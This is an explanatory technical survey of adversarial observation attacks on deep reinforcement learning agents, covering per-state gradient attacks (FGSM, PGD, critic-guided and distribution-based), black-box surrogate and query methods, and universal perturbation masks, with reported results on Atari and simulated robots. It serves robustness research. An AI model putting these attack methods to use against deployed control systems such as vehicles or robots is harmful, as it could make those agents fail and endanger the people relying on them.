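# Perturbation models for attacking deep reinforcement learning agents: per-state, universal and dynamics-aware attacks

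## What does it mean to attack a reinforcement learning agent through what it sees?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and collecting numerical rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. A change to a neural network's input that is too small for a person to notice can turn a correct output into a wrong one. Researchers first found this weakness in networks that label images. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that trained game-playing agents share it. Slightly altering the images before the network received them sharply reduced scores in all four Atari games tested. Researchers have since devised many ways of choosing the alterations. Some use only the current image, while others take into account how the game will unfold.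 The trained agent under attack is called the victim, and its weights stay fixed during the attack.

### The agent and its environment

Pong, an Atari game in which a paddle moves up and down to return a ball, is a useful running example. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks to play Pong and six other games from the screen image and the score. The emulator, the program that runs the game, holds the state, which is all the information required to compute what happens next. At each time step the agent picks an action, the emulator moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward equal to the change in score.

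The standard formal description of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The transition rule is also called the environment dynamics. In Pong, it describes how the ball bounces and how far the paddle moves.

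A policy is the function that maps what the agent receives to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one game from start to finish), usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ, giving r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and the action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a in s and then follows its policy. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows.

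A critic is a network that estimates V or Q. The agent of Mnih and colleagues, a deep Q-network (DQN), has one output per action and takes the action with the highest estimated Q, so the same network serves as both critic and policy. Actor-critic methods train a policy alongside a critic. An attacker who can read a critic can tell how much the choice of action matters in a given state. For example, "up" and "down" have very different values when the ball is about to reach the paddle, but nearly the same value when it is at the far side of the screen.

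The agent receives processed screen images rather than the emulator's state. The emulator outputs a colour image of 210 × 160 pixels, which Mnih and colleagues converted to greyscale, shrank and cropped to 84 × 84. They stacked the last four frames, so the network receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. A single frame shows the ball's position but not its velocity, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for stacking.

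The true state inside the emulator is different from the observation (the screen image, or in a robot the sensor readings) and from the agent input (the stack of processed frames). Papers often call the agent input "the state". *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021), for instance, defines the state as the last N processed observations. The distinction between observation and input matters in practice because an attacker who tampers with the newest image changes only one of the four frames in the next input, and the agent may already hold clean copies of the other three in its memory, as Tekgul and Marchal point out.

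### Where an attacker can intervene

Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks by the part of the decision process they disturb. An attacker can change observations by putting malicious code in the software that processes camera images, or by interfering with a wireless link. A compromised actuator can carry out a different action from the one the policy chose. An attacker can also change the environment's dynamics, by altering a road surface or a robot's mass distribution, so that the observations are still accurate but the policy no longer suits the environment. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list rewards and policies as further targets. Tampering with rewards matters mainly while an agent is still learning from them.

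The boundaries between types of attack are partly conventional. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) groups action tampering with attacks on the dynamics because, from the agent's side, its actions no longer have their usual effects.

At each step of an observation attack, the environment produces an observation o, the attacker adds a perturbation δ, and the policy picks an action from o + δ. The environment then moves on from the true state, which the attacker has not touched. In Pong, for example, the attack changes the image the agent receives but not the position of the ball. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave this setting its formal name, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), and illustrated it with a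 car that trusts a false GPS position and drives into a wall.

An observation attack can do harm only through the agent's decisions. A false observation at one step affects the rest of the episode only if it changes what the policy does at that step. Schott and colleagues contrast this with a change to the dynamics, which alters the next state directly.

### Measuring the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong output. Attackers search for one in two ways. They can set a limit ε on the size of the change and look for the alteration within it that shifts the output most. The fast gradient sign method, which Huang and colleagues used, takes this approach in a single step. Or they can look for the smallest alteration that changes the output.

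Both searches need a measure of how large a change to the input is, and three are common. The l∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number in the input. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. Huang and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and set each of the three limits to the size, in that norm, of a perturbation that changes every number by ε. For the Pong input with ε = 0.001, the l∞ limit lets all 28,224 numbers change by up to 0.001 each. The l2 limit allows a total distance of 0.168. The l1 limit allows changes that add up to about 28, which is enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white and leave the rest alone. In their Pong experiments,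 one l1 attack drew a fake ball below the real one. At equal ε, the l1 attacks did the most damage, but a person looking at the screen would also be most likely to notice them.

The l∞ attack at ε = 0.001 shows why it is useful to distinguish the observation from the network's input. An 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, so one level is about 0.004 on the scale used for ε, and the perturbation is a quarter of a level. Huang and colleagues note that the altered and original images are identical once stored in 8 bits. Yet the attack often cut the score by half or more. The perturbation can exist only in the decimal numbers that the network receives, so the attacker has to alter them inside the agent's software, after the image has arrived.

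A perturbation budget chosen for one task does not automatically apply to another. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) sets the budget, ε, in the raw units of each robot's sensors, so the same ε means something different in each environment.

A norm bound may not match what a real attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, argues that a defence that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, though one that withstands such changes may still fail. The first claim is plausible when a real attacker has more freedom than the norm-bounded model allows. It is weaker for an agent with a frame stack, because the model usually lets the attacker rewrite all four frames, including those already in memory, which a real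 attacker may be unable to do.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker has the victim's architecture and weights, so it can compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each input number. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, so it commonly trains a substitute network on the same task, finds perturbations that mislead the substitute, and applies them to the victim's inputs. This often works because perturbations that mislead one network tend to mislead others trained for the same purpose.

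Black-box attackers vary widely in how much they know about the victim. Huang and colleagues tested two black-box settings. In the first, the attacker knew the training environment, the learning algorithm and the network architecture, and lacked only the random initial weights. In the second, the attacker did not know the algorithm either. Attacks were strongest with full access and weakened as the attacker knew less, but in most games they still lowered scores considerably. Xiao and colleagues separately consider whether the attacker can query the victim, since an attacker who can feed it inputs and read its outputs can estimate gradients without knowing the weights. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* makes no such queries. It prepares the attack from recordings of the task done safely, though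 it does read the current observation while the robot runs.

Knowing the victim is also different from knowing the environment, and definitions of "white-box" differ on whether it includes both. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes information about the environment, while Schott and colleagues say only that the attacker may have it. An attacker who has the agent's weights but no model of Pong can work out which pixel changes will send the paddle the wrong way, but not whether that will lose the point.

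Attacks on image classifiers are usually divided into untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label, and targeted attacks, which succeed only if it gives the label the attacker chose (*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). The same distinction applies to an agent's individual decisions and to whole episodes. In a single decision, the attacker may want any action other than the usual one, or a particular action. Over an episode, the attacker may want a low return, or may want the agent to end up in a particular state. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an attack that lures the agent step by step to a state chosen in advance.

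### Why a policy is not just another classifier

Each action a policy takes helps determine the next state, so a mistake affects what the agent sees later, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph has no influence on which photograph comes next. Causing a wrong action is therefore not enough for an attack to succeed. In Lin and colleagues' Pong example, a perturbation that changes the paddle's move while the ball is far away does no harm because the agent has time to recover, but one just before the ball arrives loses the agent the point. The attacker must therefore also choose when to interfere, and an episode of L steps allows 2ᴸ such choices.

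Many researchers stress that errors accumulate. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes attacks on agents from attacks in supervised learning by how errors compound along trajectories. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a related effect in robots that learn by imitating an expert. A small error takes the robot into situations that the expert's demonstrations did not cover, where it makes further errors.

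Small disturbances do not always compound, and Young and Pugeault (2024) measured when they do in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on seven simulated control tasks with three algorithms: SAC and TD3, which learn directly from experience, and Dreamer V3, which also learns a predictive model of its environment. They then shifted the starting state by 0.0001 units and estimated the Lyapunov exponent λ, where the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs grows as e^(λt) over time t. In the simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, λ was negative under SAC and TD3, so the two runs converged. In the walking and running tasks, λ was positive for all three algorithms. In one walking example, a difference of 0.0005 degrees in torso angle led to quite different movement after 50 steps. With a controller that did nothing, λ was zero, so the sensitivity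 came from the trained policies.

Diverging motion does not always mean a lower return. Even the simple tasks had a positive λ for the state under Dreamer V3, yet their rewards converged because the state stayed within a high-reward region. In the walking and running tasks, the rewards diverged too. These experiments displaced the body itself, once and in a direction not chosen to cause harm, so they describe what happens after an attack has already disturbed an agent's motion. An observation attack must first change an action. This is a real obstacle when attacking a DQN playing Pong, since a perturbation has no effect unless it changes which action ranks highest.

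### Perturbation models

A perturbation model specifies what an attacker may change and at which steps, how large the change may be, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker is trying to achieve. The attacker might change every pixel, a patch of the image, the agent's action or the friction of the floor. Security researchers would call a perturbation model a threat model, and they usually describe it in terms of goals, capabilities and knowledge. Here, capabilities are split into what may change and by how much, because attacks on agents differ so much in what they change.

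In the white-box attack of Huang and colleagues, the attacker has full access to the weights and may change the whole four-frame input at every step, within ε under the chosen norm. Each change is computed to make the policy's preferred action less likely. Huang and colleagues judged the attack by the return over an episode, but this objective considers only the current decision.

A per-state attack computes a new perturbation for each state without accounting for later states. A universal attack computes a single perturbation, often called a mask, in advance and adds it to every observation.

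"Dynamics-aware" attacks are harder to define because the term has three senses. In the first, the attacker plans over the dynamics, choosing each perturbation for its long-term effect. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) does this by training a second agent to mislead the victim. In the second, the attacker keeps the false observations consistent with the dynamics, so that the victim sees a sequence of events that could really have happened. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach and limits how far the victim's experience may depart statistically from normal. In the third, the attacker changes the dynamics and leaves the observations truthful.

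One attack can be dynamics-aware in more than one sense. Franzmeyer and colleagues train their attacker to lower the victim's return over whole episodes, so it plans ahead as well as keeping the victim's observations plausible. The literature also uses "dynamics" inconsistently. A table in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) marks attacks as including dynamics if they take the dynamics into account, while the "dynamics attacks" of *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* are forces and parameter shifts that change how the environment behaves.

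## How are perturbations computed separately for each state?

A per-state attack solves a new optimisation problem at every time step. The attacker picks a loss function that measures how wrong the policy's output is, then searches for the change to the current input x, within the budget ε, that raises the loss most. Published attacks differ mainly in their loss function and in how thoroughly they search.

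### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose first that the network is linear and the agent has two actions. Let the gap g(x) = w·x be the score of the agent's preferred action minus the score of the other, where w holds one weight for each input number. The agent switches actions when the gap falls below zero. A perturbation η changes the gap by w·η. If no input number may change by more than ε, the attacker reduces the gap most by moving every number by the full ε against the sign of its weight, so η = −ε sign(w). The gap then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

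With many inputs, tiny changes add up. If each of the 28,224 weights for a Pong input has size 0.01 and every number changes by 0.001, the gap shifts by 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.28, although the l2 size of the perturbation is only 0.168. If each number instead moves up or down by 0.001 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.0017, 168 times smaller.

Huang and colleagues point out that deep networks, though nonlinear, often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions of their input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) relies on this. The attacker computes the gradient of a loss J at the current input and treats the network as linear, which gives the perturbation η = ε sign(∇J). Huang and colleagues used J = −log π(a*|x), where π(a*|x) is the probability that the policy gives to its preferred action a*. Raising J makes that action less likely. In image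 classification, the loss usually depends on the correct label. An agent's inputs aren't labelled with a correct action, so Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained policy prefers the right one. Some later papers, such as *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), call the attack MinBest because it minimises the probability of the best action.

A DQN needs an extra step because it in effect gives its top-ranked action a probability of 1. A very small change to the input almost never changes which action ranks first, so the gradient of J is zero nearly everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Huang and colleagues therefore used a softmax to convert the Q-values into probabilities that vary smoothly with the input, p(a) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ exp Q(x, b), where the sum runs over all actions b. They used the softmax only to compute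 the perturbation, and the agent still took the top-ranked action.

With the softmax in place, the gradient is

∇J = Σ p(b) [∇Q(x, b) − ∇Q(x, a*)], summed over the actions b other than a*.

Each bracket is the direction that most quickly closes the gap between a* and one alternative. With two actions there is only one gap, and the attack is the same as in the linear example. With more actions, the alternatives that the network rates highly get the most weight. The attack therefore tends to push the agent towards its second choice, which may be almost as good as its first.

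Under the l2 limit, the perturbation points along the gradient, η = ε√d ∇J/‖∇J‖₂, where d is the number of inputs, so inputs with larger gradients change more. Under the l1 limit, the attacker pushes inputs to their lowest or highest values one at a time, starting with those that have the largest gradients, until the changes add up to εd.

Because of how Huang and colleagues matched the three limits, any perturbation within the l∞ limit is also within the l2 limit, and any within the l2 limit is also within the l1 limit. The l1 attacker therefore has the most freedom at equal ε, which helps explain why the l1 attacks did the most damage. In the linear example with equal weights, all three attacks shift the gap by 0.28. If 28 of the weights were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the l∞ attack would still shift the gap by only about 0.28, while an l1 attack concentrated on those 28 pixels could shift it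 by 2.8.

### The first experiments

Huang and colleagues attacked agents playing Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents for each game with DQN, A3C and TRPO, the last two of which learn probabilities over actions. All the networks had the same architecture. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, discarded those that scored below 80% of the best policy's score, and kept at most three. Each result is the average undiscounted return over ten episodes.

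Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable, and in many of them agents lost at least half their return at ε = 0.001. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially under l∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This ranking is tentative because each combination was tested on at most three policies, and some, such as A3C on Seaquest, on only one.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) applied FGSM beyond Atari, to agents that direct simulated army units in the strategy game StarCraft II. They chose FGSM over stronger attacks because it requires little computation. The agents received a 256 × 256 map image and 287 other numbers, such as the health and position of units. Small perturbations degraded the performance of agents trained with A3C and with PPO, another widely used actor-critic algorithm.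 Partially trained agents appeared to resist the perturbations better than fully trained ones.

### Taking several steps

The linear approximation gets worse as the input moves away from its starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, gives the update as

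x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α sign(∇J(xₖ))),

where α is the step size and clip brings every number back to within ε of its original value. FGSM is the special case of one step with α = ε.

Zhang and colleagues ran a ten-step version against DQN agents in 2020, with a budget of one grey level (1/255) per pixel. The average score in Pong fell from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. In Freeway it fell from 34 to 0, and in BankHeist from 1,308 to 56. An attacker with access to the weights can therefore defeat an ordinary DQN completely in some games without knowing how the game's state changes over time.

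An attacker can also search for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's top-ranked action. Korkmaz did this with an optimisation method that Carlini and Wagner had developed for image classifiers. The size of the perturbation shows how close each input is to a different decision, which helps identify where a policy is sensitive. These perturbations are not necessarily more harmful than others, because the action that is easiest to trigger may reduce the agent's reward very little.

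### Aiming for the worst action

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) argued in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* that the original method makes the best action less likely without guaranteeing that a bad one becomes more likely. Their attacker instead uses the critic to find the action with the lowest Q-value in the current state, then raises the probability of that action. Image classification has no equivalent target, because no wrong label is inherently worse than the others.

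For a DQN-type agent, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss once and scales it to length 1. It then moves the observation along this direction by several random step lengths. For each resulting candidate, it finds the action the agent would take and the value the critic gives that action in the true state, and it keeps the candidate with the lowest value. This check is an important difference from Huang and colleagues' attack, which adds its perturbation without checking whether the action has changed.

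Pattanaik and colleagues compared attacks on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Their gradient attack, which checks candidates with the critic, did the most damage, followed by random noise with the same check. FGSM did worse, as did a version that followed the gradient for many steps without checking candidates along the way. On these tasks, checking candidates seems to have mattered more than following the gradient closely. But the observations have only four numbers for the pole and two for the car, so random sampling covers most of the possibilities. Random sampling would be much less useful in Pong, where random noise is much weaker than a perturbation that follows the gradient. Agents that used smooth radial basis functions instead of a deep network lost less under all the attacks.

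Continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, need a different loss because the attacker cannot list them all and pick the worst. The attacker can instead run the policy on the perturbed observation, have the critic evaluate the resulting action, and use the gradient to adjust the perturbation so that the critic's value falls. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes this, along with FGSM and PGD, as a natural choice for an attacker with white-box access to an actor-critic agent.

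Zhang and colleagues found a mistake in the original formula. Pattanaik and colleagues computed the gradient of Q(x, π(x)), which combines the effect of changing the agent's true state with the effect of changing the policy's action. An observation attack can change only the action. The corrected attack therefore keeps the true state s fixed in the critic and perturbs only the policy's input. It takes several steps down the gradient of Q(s, π(xₖ)), and Zhang and colleagues found it more successful than the original.

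Even the corrected attack depends on an accurate critic, because poor value estimates can make the gradient point the wrong way. The critic may also be unavailable, since an actor-critic agent needs it only for training. PPO and TRPO are harder to attack this way because they learn only V(s), the value of a state, and not the value of each action. Zhang and colleagues tried attacking PPO by finding the observation with the lowest V, but this often worked badly. In Pong, such an attack might show the agent an image in which it is about to lose the point. The agent would then respond sensibly to that image, which might do no harm in the real game.

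### Attacks that do without the victim's critic

Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that avoid the victim's own critic. The maximal action difference attack uses no critic at all. It looks for the observation that changes the policy's output most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Many policies for continuous control draw their actions from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and a fixed covariance Σ. For these, the attacker maximises

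(μ(s) − μ(x))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(x)),

which is the squared distance between the normal and the perturbed mean action, relative to the policy's usual spread. The divergence is at its minimum when the observation is unaltered, so its gradient there is zero and an attack that starts at that point cannot move. Zhang and colleagues got round this by adding random noise to each step.

Zhang and colleagues justified the maximal action difference attack with a theorem that an attacker can lower a policy's value by at most a constant α times the largest change that a permitted perturbation makes to the action probabilities. The theorem implies that an attack must change the policy's output to do harm, but not that the largest change does the most harm. A robot can make a very different movement and still stay on its feet. The bound is also very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, α is about 19,800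 times the largest reward, while the discounted return can never exceed 100 times the largest reward. On the simulated two-legged robot Walker2d, the maximal action difference attack reduced a PPO agent's average reward only from 4,620 to 4,469, while Zhang and colleagues' other attack reduced it to 914.

The other attack, robust Sarsa, begins by training a new critic. The attacker runs the frozen victim and records each state s, action a and reward r, along with the next state s′ and action a′. It then trains a network Q so that Q(s, a) equals r + γQ(s′, a′), which is how the older Sarsa algorithm learns values. The attacker no longer needs the victim's own critic, but it still needs the policy's weights to compute gradients.

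The word "robust" refers to a second term in the training loss. Because the critic is a neural network, a slight change to the action can sharply lower its estimate even when the action's true value has barely changed. An attacker who followed that drop would exploit an error in the critic without harming the victim. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalised the largest change in Q(s, a) over a small neighbourhood of each recorded action. On the one-legged Hopper, the attack reduced a PPO agent's average reward from 3,168 to 2,757 without the penalty and to 779 with it. The penalty also strengthened the attack on Walker2d, but weakened it on Humanoid, where the average reward was 1,036 with the penalty and 716 without it.

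A critic accounts for the future by estimating the return from the rest of the episode. But a robust Sarsa critic learns from an undisturbed victim, so it estimates the return as if the victim will act normally from the next step onwards, which is false in a sustained attack. The attacker chooses each perturbation as if it were the last, which is why these attacks still count as per-state.

### Shifting the whole distribution of actions

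A policy that outputs action probabilities already contains some of the information in a critic. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) makes this precise for optimal policies, defined as those whose probabilities are a softmax of the action values. Such a policy always gives more valuable actions higher probabilities, so an attacker can find the most damaging perturbation by maximising the cross-entropy between the perturbed and normal policies, without using the action values. The argument is weaker for real agents, whose probabilities may not follow the true values as closely.

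In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a similar idea for continuous actions. They criticised the common practice of sampling one action from the normal policy and one from the perturbed policy, then trying to increase the difference between them. A single sample is a noisy estimate of the policy. The agent can also respond by choosing a nearby action that works just as well, such as a slightly different steering angle.

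Their attack, distribution-aware projected gradient descent (DAPGD), compares the full distributions using the Bhattacharyya distance,

−ln ∫ √(π(a|x) π(a|s)) da,

where s is the normal observation and x the perturbed one. The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as their overlap shrinks. For discrete actions a sum replaces the integral, as *CIVA* (2026) sets out. The attacker adds a little random noise to the observation, takes 50 or 100 sign-gradient steps that increase the distance, and keeps every sensor value within ε = 0.1 of the original.

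Duan and colleagues tested the attack on simulated cars that steer by lidar and other sensors. The cars had to reach a goal, drive in a circle or press buttons. They trained the agents with TRPO. Each figure below is the average reward over three runs of 1,000 episodes each. TPGD is a variant of PGD whose loss is a KL divergence. For TPGD and DAPGD, the table gives the better of the results from 50 and 100 steps.

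| Task | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | TPGD | DAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 23.1 | 24.6 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Button | 9.1 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

The comparison between FGSM and PGD supports Duan and colleagues' criticism of sampled actions. Fifty steps of PGD did less damage than a single step of FGSM on all three tasks, so searching longer did not help when the loss was poor. The advantage of DAPGD is less clear. They report that it reduced rewards by 18.67% more than the best competing attack on average, but most of that comes from the Button task, where the margin was about 45%. On the other two tasks it was between 5% and 7%, and on Goal the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

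Mathematically, too, an attack that maximises the Bhattacharyya distance should differ little from the maximal action difference attack, which maximises the KL divergence. For two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence, so the same perturbation maximises both, and even the individual sign-gradient steps are identical. The choice can matter only if the policy's covariance changes with the observation or if the actions are discrete. Duan and colleagues did find that the Bhattacharyya distance beat the KL divergence and two other measures at every number of steps they tried, but they reported this comparison only for Button.

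### Attacks without the victim's weights

All of these methods need gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot compute directly. The attacker can instead compute them on a substitute network, called a surrogate. Huang and colleagues tested every pairing of surrogate and victim among their best policies. Attacks generally weakened as the attacker knew less about the victim, but l1 attacks were an exception. For most games and algorithms, l1 attacks computed on a surrogate trained with a different algorithm worked nearly as well as those computed with full access to the victim. One plausible reason is that networks trained on the same game must all respond to the few pixels that show objects such as the ball.

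An attacker who can query the victim can make the surrogate resemble it more closely. Xiao and colleagues fed observations to a DQN victim, recorded its Q-values, and trained the surrogate to reproduce the resulting action probabilities. They then ran FGSM on the surrogate. In the driving simulator TORCS, this imitation attack did more damage than perturbations transferred from an independently trained network. But it requires access to the victim's score for every action, and many deployed systems would expose only the action they take.

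Xiao and colleagues also estimated the gradient directly, without a surrogate. The finite-difference method raises one input number by a small amount δ, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the losses:

∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [J(x + δeᵢ) − J(x − δeᵢ)] / 2δ,

where eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. This takes two queries per number, or 14,112 for one 84 × 84 image. A stack of four such images would need 56,448. The method also requires scores, because a small change to one pixel will hardly ever change the action itself.

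Xiao and colleagues reduced the number of queries by using the fact that large gradients tend to cluster in parts of an image. The attacker estimates the gradient at a few random pixels, keeps those where it exceeds a threshold, tests their neighbours, and repeats. Ten rounds took about 1,230 queries per image, and a hundred rounds took about 6,000. Attacks on the driving agent were about as damaging as those that used the full gradient estimate, but they still classed the method as too slow for use in real time. An Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame makes 15 decisions a second, so even with ten rounds per image an attacker would need more than 18,000 queries a second to keep up.

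*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) queries the victim only during a training phase before the attack. It trains a generator network that turns each image into a perturbation in a single pass. A second network learns to distinguish altered images from clean ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that are hard to see. A "shadow" critic estimates the victim's return and guides the generator towards harmful changes. A learned model of the environment supplies simulated experience, which reduces the number of real interactions. With each pixel changed by at most 8/255, an agent's average reward on the simulated running task Cheetah Run was 1.6 under SEBA, compared with 150.7 under white-box PGD.

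The generator still computes a separate perturbation for each image. Unlike the critic in robust Sarsa, its shadow critic learns from episodes in which the attack is already under way, so its estimates account for later perturbations.

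## Can one fixed perturbation mislead an agent in every state?

An attacker who computes a new perturbation for each state has to finish before the agent acts. A universal perturbation removes this time pressure because the attacker computes it once, in advance, and then only adds it to each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that universal perturbations can make image classifiers mislabel most photographs, and several groups have since adapted the idea to agents.

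### Averaging gradients over the first frames

The simplest method extends FGSM from one frame to several. Xiao and colleagues let the victim play undisturbed for the first k frames of an episode, averaged the gradients of the loss at those frames, and took the sign:

η = ε sign((1/k) Σ ∇J(xᵢ)).

They then added η to every later frame of the episode, reasoning that consecutive frames are highly correlated, so a perturbation computed on early frames should still work on later ones.

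The best number of frames, k, depended on the game. In Pong, ten frames were enough for a strong attack. In the driving game Enduro, 160 frames worked better than 10 or 60. In the driving simulator TORCS, 60 frames gave reasonably good results, while random noise applied in the same way had little effect.

A black-box attacker can build the same kind of mask from gradients estimated by finite differences. Each estimate takes many queries to the victim, but the attacker needs estimates only for the first k frames. To reduce the number of queries further, Xiao and colleagues used only the 20% of frames in which the Q-values varied most between actions. In TORCS, masks built from these frames did more damage than masks built from the 20% with the least variation.

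They also offer a proof that high-variance frames are better to attack, but it assumes that a successful attack reduces return more in states where the Q-values vary more. This need not be true, because the attack may only switch the agent between two good actions while a third, terrible action accounts for the variance. The proof also covers only an attack on a single frame, not a mask computed from some frames and added to others. The TORCS comparison is better evidence than the proof.

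### Building a mask one state at a time

Xiao and colleagues classed their white-box attack as fast enough to run in real time, but Tekgul and Marchal disagreed because the attacker has to compute a new mask during every episode. On their hardware, this took between 5.3 and 7.2 seconds in Pong, where a new frame arrives every 0.017 seconds. Unless the attacker paused the game, the agent would make about 100 more decisions before the mask was ready. Tekgul and Marchal's simplest remedy, OSFW(U), computes the averaged-gradient mask once, from a recorded episode, and reuses it in all later ones.

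Tekgul and Marchal's other two attacks, UAP-S and UAP-O, adapt the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The attacker copies the victim's network, records the states of one episode, and keeps only the critical ones. For each state, the attacker converts the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and calculates their variance across actions. A state is critical if this variance is at least the average for the episode. In Pong, states where the ball is about to reach the paddle should be critical.

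The attacker then starts with an empty mask r = 0 and goes through the critical states one by one. If adding r to a state already changes the agent's action, the attacker moves on. Otherwise the attacker finds the smallest extra change Δr that does so, adds it to r, and clips every number in r to between −ε and ε. A change made for one state can undo the effect on another, so the attacker goes through the states repeatedly. The loop stops when the mask changes the action in 95% of them or when it reaches a limit on the number of passes. (The clipping formula in the paper contains an apparent misprint. Taken literally, it would set every non-zero number in the mask to 1.)

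A method called DeepFool finds Δr. For a linear network with two actions and gap g(x) = w·x, the smallest change in l2 norm that closes the gap is

Δr = −g(x) w / ‖w‖₂².

DeepFool approximates the network as linear near the current input, moves to the nearest point where the approximation predicts a different action, and repeats until the network's actual action changes. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full ε, even when a smaller change would be enough. UAP-S and UAP-O masks are therefore fainter than FGSM perturbations at the same ε.

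Like other searches for the smallest change, DeepFool targets whichever alternative action is easiest to trigger. Only the selection of critical states takes into account how much reward the agent would lose by taking a wrong action.

UAP-S has a separate 84 × 84 mask for each of the four frames in the stack, or 28,224 numbers in total. UAP-O uses a single mask of 7,056 numbers for every frame, computed by averaging the DeepFool change over the four frames at each step.

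Using the same mask on every frame, as UAP-O does, can weaken the attack. If a network estimates the ball's velocity by subtracting one frame from the next, adding the same mask to both leaves the difference unchanged. UAP-S can add a different mask to each frame and so create false movement. However, a UAP-O attacker does not need to know a frame's position in the stack.

### Damage and speed

Tekgul and Marchal attacked DQN, PPO and A2C agents (A2C is another actor-critic method) in Pong, Breakout and Freeway, and averaged the return over ten episodes. FGSM, which computes a new perturbation for every state, did the most damage. UAP-S came second in almost every case, and once ε reached 0.004 it cut the return by more than half in all nine combinations of agent and game. Tekgul and Marchal report that every attack completely destroyed the agent's performance at ε = 0.01, except against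 the PPO agent in Freeway. Random noise of the same size caused no significant drop.

"Completely" is a slight exaggeration, as their results for DQN at ε = 0.01 show.

| Game | No attack | FGSM | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −19.8 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The averaged-gradient mask, OSFW(U), did at least as well here as the two more elaborate masks. Pong scores are a poor way to compare the attacks at this budget, because −21 is the lowest possible score.

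Adding a finished mask took about 0.027 milliseconds per state, compared with an average of 1.8 milliseconds for FGSM. Preparing the mask took 5 to 7 seconds for OSFW(U), 11 to 42 seconds for UAP-S and 56 to 138 seconds for UAP-O. The attacker has about 16 milliseconds between frames, so FGSM is also fast enough. Masks' speed is decisive only against slower methods, such as iterative attacks or masks computed during the game. Tekgul and Marchal's stronger argument against FGSM is that it has to rewrite frames already in the agent's memory.

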